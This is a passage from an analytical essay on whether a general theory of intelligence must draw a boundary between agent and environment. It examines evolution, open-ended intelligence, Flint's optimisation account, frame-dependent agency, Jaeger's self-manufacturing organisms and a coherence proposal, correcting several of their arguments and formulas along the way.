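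4. A general theory of intelligence should require only what every intelligent system has.
5. Therefore a general theory should not require a boundary, and should treat agent and environment as an indivisible unit.

The first two premises explain why people use boundaries and who decides where they go. Both would be true even if every theory of intelligence needed a boundary, so the argument depends on premises 3 and 4. These support only the first half of the conclusion. According to the same slides, a general theory must allow internal representations but not require them. The same reasoning would give a theory that allows boundaries but does not require them, whereas treating agent and environment as indivisible rules boundaries out.

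### Evolution, groups and robots that change shape

Evolution is the most important case for Arjonilla and Kobayashi. They compare it with theories of free will in which a person thinks of several possible futures, partly by chance, and then chooses one. In evolution, mutation produces the alternatives and natural selection filters them. They say evolution has no well-defined boundary as an agent. A likely reason is that mutations happen inside organisms, while selection depends largely on their surroundings, so a boundary around the organisms would leave out much of what determines selection.

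A modeller can still draw one. Suppose an antibiotic reaches a population of bacteria. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$ and $f_i$ the average number of descendants that each member leaves. The share in the next generation is

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}$$

This has the same form as AIXI's rule for updating the weights of its hypotheses. The shares correspond to the weights, and the numbers of descendants correspond to the probabilities of the latest percept under each hypothesis. If 1% of the bacteria are resistant and leave two descendants each, while the others leave 0.5 on average, the odds of resistance quadruple in every generation. After five generations, 91% of the bacteria are resistant. In this description the population is the learner, its mixture of types is its memory, and the antibiotic belongs to the environment. If some bacteria release an enzyme that breaks down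 the antibiotic, the modeller could put the enzyme on either side of the boundary, but would find it hard to justify the choice.

It is also debatable whether evolution is generally intelligent. Arjonilla and Kobayashi argue that reaching goals faster does not bring a system closer to general intelligence, and that avoiding mistakes doesn't either, unless the number of attempts is limited. But a program that guesses a 20-digit binary password at random will succeed after about a million attempts on average. If neither speed nor mistakes matter, it is hard to say why evolution is intelligent and this program isn't.

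A group of agents has many possible boundaries, and the modeller must choose one but is always able to. With five robots, any of the 31 non-empty subsets could count as the agent, with any remaining robots belonging to its environment. If the robots plan together over a radio link, it is natural to describe them as one agent with five bodies. If the link fails, it is more natural to describe them as five agents.

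Robots that change shape cause a different problem. Suppose a robot made of six modules splits into two robots of three, and one of them picks up a camera it finds. Its sets of actions and observations have now changed, which violates the assumption of fixed channels. Listing every possible action beforehand, as Majeed proposes, would handle the split but not equipment that nobody foresaw. Still, someone can say at each moment which modules are working together, so the boundary can be set even though it moves during the run.

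These cases support the premise that a general theory should not assume a single boundary that stays fixed forever. That premise is weaker than premise 3, which none of the cases establishes.

### Agents as the result of a process

If a boundary can move, it can also form and disappear, and the standard loop describes neither. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that agents do not appear ready-made. They begin with the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of individuation, the process by which an individual and the surroundings that matter to it form together.

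One of their examples is an argument between two people. At first the two disagree about nearly everything. Each exchange settles some points, which limit what they can sensibly say next, and what they say next may change the settled points. Weinbaum and Veitas describe this as a chain that alternates between structures and operations:

$$S_1\to O_1\to S_2\to O_2\to S_3\to\cdots$$

Each structure constrains the operations that can follow it, and each operation changes the structure. When some structures and operations start to recur, an individual has formed. In the example, the individual is a pair of people with a joint position, though their remaining disagreements may still break the pair up. Weinbaum and Veitas compare the process to a program that rewrites its own code while it runs.

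They call the intelligence of such formative processes open-ended intelligence, and say that natural evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. They also argue that an intelligence with a fixed goal can't be fully general, and that a "universal goal" combining all possible goals would be absurd because serving some would harm others. In their view, general intelligence therefore starts with finding problems, before solving them.

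One of Weinbaum and Veitas's objections to the standard definition of intelligence is that it excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, because nobody can infer such agents' responses in advance without knowing their goals. This objection has become weaker since 2015, because work on reflective oracles showed how a learner can give positive probability to opponents as powerful as itself. That work does not cover goals that emerge only during the interaction, which also interest Weinbaum and Veitas.

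The theory of open-ended intelligence gives less support to the convenience argument than it might seem to. In this theory, whether something is an individual depends on the relations that have stabilised among its parts, not on an external observer, so its boundary is temporary but real. The theory is also meant to complement Legg and Hutter's definition, not replace it. It has no measure of intelligence, and it applies so widely that even rivers, buildings and wars have at least a limited form of intelligence.

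### Optimisation without an optimiser

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* gives a more precise description that begins with the whole system. An optimising system must move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keep doing so despite disturbances.

Flint's first example is a computer that calculates the square root of two by making $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. At each step, the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate:

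$$x\leftarrow x-0.001\times 4x(x^2-2)$$

Starting from 1, the estimate settles at about 1.41421, and it still settles there if someone changes it to 10 during the run. With this step size, every positive number up to about 15.8 leads to the correct answer, but −1 leads to −1.41421, and 30 makes the estimates grow without limit. Flint's claim that the program recovers from any value is therefore too broad.

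The definition doesn't require identifying which part of the computer does the optimising, and in some systems there is no good way to do so. A tree grows towards its full size even if it loses leaves or branches, and it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. Its DNA isn't clearly a separate optimising part, because every cell has a copy and damage to a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth. Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises.

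A robot that moves a vase to a particular spot does divide in this way. If someone moves the vase, the robot can bring it back, but a tiny change to the robot's memory may stop it altogether. Flint calls the extent to which a system divides like this its duality. A small change to the robot's memory can also give it a different target. For the tree to grow leaves of another shape, all of its cells would need new genes at once. Flint suggests that being able to change a system's target so easily may point to something like the concept of an agent.

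On Flint's account, some systems therefore have a boundary and others don't, depending on how they respond to disturbances. However, optimisation in this sense differs from intelligence. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimising system, while a neural network that identifies faces is not an optimising system at all, although Flint considers it intelligent. The definition also doesn't explain how a system learns which actions work.

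In another essay, *Beware over use of the agent model*, Flint calls the agent model a good abstraction but warns against using no other, because people then can't distinguish features of the world from features of the model. In a comment below the essay, Flint compares this to modelling a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that one forgets the two differ. Flint adds that people who think of themselves as agents will tend to build AI systems as agents, so a rough description of humans becomes an accurate description of machines.

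Flint treats some of what the agent model describes as real rather than projected. In the essay, Flint says that the future of life on Earth depends on what about eight billion humans do, and that this is a fact about the world rather than a choice of where to look. Flint asks what a good second model would be but doesn't provide one.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of four choices an observer has to make first. The paper starts from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which it divides into four conditions: an agent is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them.

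| Condition | Example | What the observer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A person uses a stick | Whether the stick is part of the person |
| Source of action | A wrecking ball knocks over a wall | Which causal variables to include |
| Goal | A broken thermostat always sets the room to 20° | Which goals are meaningful |
| Adaptivity | A fixed rule turns the heating on when it is cold | Which changes in behaviour count as adaptation |

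The example of the stick comes from Niels Bohr. Abel and colleagues report that Harutyunyan, in the unpublished 2020 essay *What Is an Agent?*, considers it reasonable either to include the stick or to leave it out. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose causal test for agents depends on the choice of variables.

An observer can attribute a goal to anything. One could say that a broken thermostat has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which goals are real. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The observer needs an additional principle to choose between goals, such as a preference for simple ones.

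Whether a system counts as adaptive depends on a similar choice. The heating rule's output changes with the temperature, but the same temperature always produces the same output, so the rule itself never changes. An observer can count the change in output as adaptation or require a change in the rule.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they offer no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame. Their main claim covers every measurement of agency, but some of the supporting claims are weaker. For instance, they claim only that two plausible choices of variables sometimes give different verdicts on where an action comes from, which doesn't show that the verdict always varies. They also call the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from there being several plausible options. In their example of a bird flapping its wings, it is hard to think of a sensible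 frame in which the movement doesn't come from the bird.

Even if agency is frame-dependent, it still requires a boundary. Every frame includes one, as every set of coordinates has an origin, and the other three conditions apply only after someone has chosen it. Frame-dependence therefore supports premise 2 of the convenience argument. Abel and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires agency.

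Two of the researchers, Abel and Harutyunyan, had already criticised the environment spotlight as the first of three "dogmas" in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the value of each action, describes only one way an agent might work. Harutyunyan had made the same criticism in the 2020 essay. The second dogma is to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. The third is the hypothesis that every goal can be expressed as maximising reward.

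"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" proposes abandoning the first two dogmas and treating the third with more care. This proposal is compatible with frame-dependence, since a standard model of an agent could take the boundary as an input, just as a Markov decision process takes a set of states. However, it would lead the field away from treating agent and environment as one unit.

### Boundaries that organisms make for themselves

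Under the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, as Abel and colleagues present it, a system that lacks any of the conditions is not an agent. *Agent*, an undated web page on research into the structure of agents, similarly lists five parts as essential: a boundary, input and output channels, a world model, values and a mechanism for choosing actions. These definitions make a boundary necessary for agents. An argument that general intelligence requires a boundary must also show that only agents can have general intelligence.

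Jaeger supplies an argument for that step, as well as an account of where boundaries come from. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes living things as systems that manufacture themselves. A cell does this in three connected ways:

1. Its metabolism produces proteins, lipids and other large molecules.
2. These molecules fold and assemble into working parts, including membranes, but only in the right chemical conditions.
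3. The membranes and their transport proteins maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves the cell.

A cell's membrane keeps its chemistry going, and that chemistry builds the membrane. Jaeger says that an organism's individuality comes from maintaining this organisation over time and passing it on to its offspring. A cell therefore has a boundary without an observer having to draw one. The cell will die if its membrane breaks, even if a biologist's description of it leaves the membrane out.

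This is a good reply to premise 2, which says that people set boundaries artificially, but it doesn't settle every question about where a boundary lies. For example, a spider builds its web, and the web catches the food the spider needs to build more web. Each helps maintain the other, so self-manufacture alone doesn't clearly put the web outside the spider. The boundary that matters for survival may also differ from the one that matters in a task. A person's skin stays where it is when they pick up a stick, even if the stick becomes part of how they sense the ground.

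Jaeger links agency to intelligence through goals. His definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, and he argues that only self-manufacturing systems do this, since their first goal is to stay alive. An algorithm's goals always come from the people who build and use it. He concludes that current kinds of algorithms are very unlikely to achieve general intelligence.

Someone who defines general intelligence by performance would reject this, because Jaeger's definition excludes even a system that solves every problem people give it. Jaeger also wrote in 2023 that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous and ill-defined problems. That claim is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has done well on games whose goals it had to discover. Jaeger could still reply that a computer game is what he calls a small world, in which all data are explicit and well defined.

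His account separates robots from organisms, which Arjonilla and Kobayashi treat together. Premise 2 may be true of robots, because an engineer decides where a robot's boundary lies, but it is false of bacteria and people, because an organism produces its own boundary.

### Whose success a score measures

Goal-based measures of intelligence need a boundary for another reason. Suppose two flats end the day with a clean floor 95% of the time. In the first, a robot vacuum does the cleaning. In the second, the vacuum is broken and the owner sweeps. A measure that treats each flat as an indivisible unit gives both a score of 95%.

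We could find out what the vacuum contributes by replacing it with a brick. The first flat's score would fall to 0%, while the second's would stay at 95%. But we would first have to decide what to take out and what to leave, which means drawing a boundary around the vacuum. Legg and Hutter also draw a boundary in their measure by scoring a policy.

The problem also affects Arjonilla and Kobayashi's description of general intelligence as the fulfilment of goals. When bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, they flourish and the patient gets worse. The bacteria and the patient form one system, and the same event is a success or a failure depending on whose goal we use. Weinbaum and Veitas make the related point that defining a goal gives an agent a unique perspective on its environment.

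A theorist can avoid naming an agent by scoring states of the whole system. Flint's target configurations work this way, and so does a utility function that counts all the live cells in the Game of Life. Such a score is enough to tell whether a world is moving towards a given state. But to compare two vacuums, the theorist still has to change one part of the world and keep the rest the same.

### Coherence between agent and environment

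In a later proposal, *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) argue that intelligent behaviour needs a second principle besides reward whenever the agent's current state doesn't contain everything relevant about the past. They call this principle coherence, a drive towards a good coupling between agent and environment.

The proposal starts with actions that change the surroundings to make a task easier, as when expert Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen even though they could do so in their heads. In a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps it in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the two ways of storing the address do not differ in any relevant way, so the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

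Eventual reward could explain why Otto uses the notebook, since it gets him to the museum. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that such behaviour may increase reward, but they deny that reward drives it. One of their reasons is that a learning algorithm has trouble connecting a note with a reward that arrives much later. This shows that learning from reward is difficult in such cases, but not that it is impossible. A better way to assign credit to earlier actions might overcome the difficulty.

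Their formal sketch begins with a common way to estimate the value of an action, which multiplies features $\phi$ by weights $w$. They interpret the features as how the environment appears and the weights as what the agent values. They then replace these ordinary numbers with complex numbers, which have an angle $\theta$ as well as a size:

$$w^*\phi=|w||\phi|\,\big[\cos(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)+i\sin(\theta_\phi-\theta_w)\big]$$

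Here $w^*$ is the conjugate of $w$, with the same size and the opposite angle. Coherence means the two angles match. If the sizes are 2 and 3, matching angles give a value of 6. If the angles differ by 60°, the value has a real part of 3 and an imaginary part of about 5.2. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the imaginary part as tension between agent and environment. The agent can reduce it by changing its weights or by learning to represent the environment with different features.

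This formalism keeps the boundary, because the features are outside the agent and the weights are inside. The modeller may choose where to put it, for instance by treating either the raw observations or the whole learned state as features. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that the boundary disappears only in a limiting case, where the product becomes $|w|^2$ and has no term for the environment. They describe this as the case where $w$ is the conjugate of $\phi$, but their formula then gives $\phi^2$. The product is $|w|^2$ when $w$ equals $\phi$.

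Even with that correction, the boundary disappears only from the notation. Saying that the weights equal the features still requires both weights and features, and Otto can still lose a notebook that once matched perfectly. Harutyunyan and colleagues present a conceptual sketch without an algorithm or an experiment, and leave the technical development for later. They aim to improve the relation between the two sides of the boundary rather than remove the boundary.

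### From an arbitrary location to no boundary

Arjonilla and Kobayashi compare the human-centred view of intelligence with Ptolemy's astronomy, and their own view with that of Copernicus. The comparison also illustrates a gap in their argument. Copernicus moved the centre of the planets' motion from the Earth to a point near the Sun, but his system still had a centre. Newton's mechanics later let astronomers calculate the same motions from masses and distances, without giving any body a special position. To do without a centre, astronomers needed a new theory that recovered the old predictions, not just a demonstration that the centre could be somewhere else.

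Premise 2 and Jiang's theorem likewise show at most that the boundary between agent and environment could be somewhere else.

The usefulness of the agent–environment boundary doesn't prove that a theory needs it. In 1824, Sadi Carnot found that the efficiency of an ideal heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. He treated heat as a fluid that nothing could create or destroy. Physicists later abandoned the fluid theory but kept his result. The theorems about AIXI might likewise survive the loss of the boundary, although nobody has yet derived them without it.

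The remaining disagreement is largely about which systems count as intelligent. Arjonilla and Kobayashi include evolution, so under premise 4 a general theory must cover a process whose boundary is hard to place. Jaeger reserves general intelligence for self-manufacturing organisms, all of which have boundaries. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an ability of agents, so a boundary follows from the definition. Each conclusion about the boundary therefore depends on a prior choice about which systems are intelligent, and evidence about where people draw boundaries can't settle that choice.
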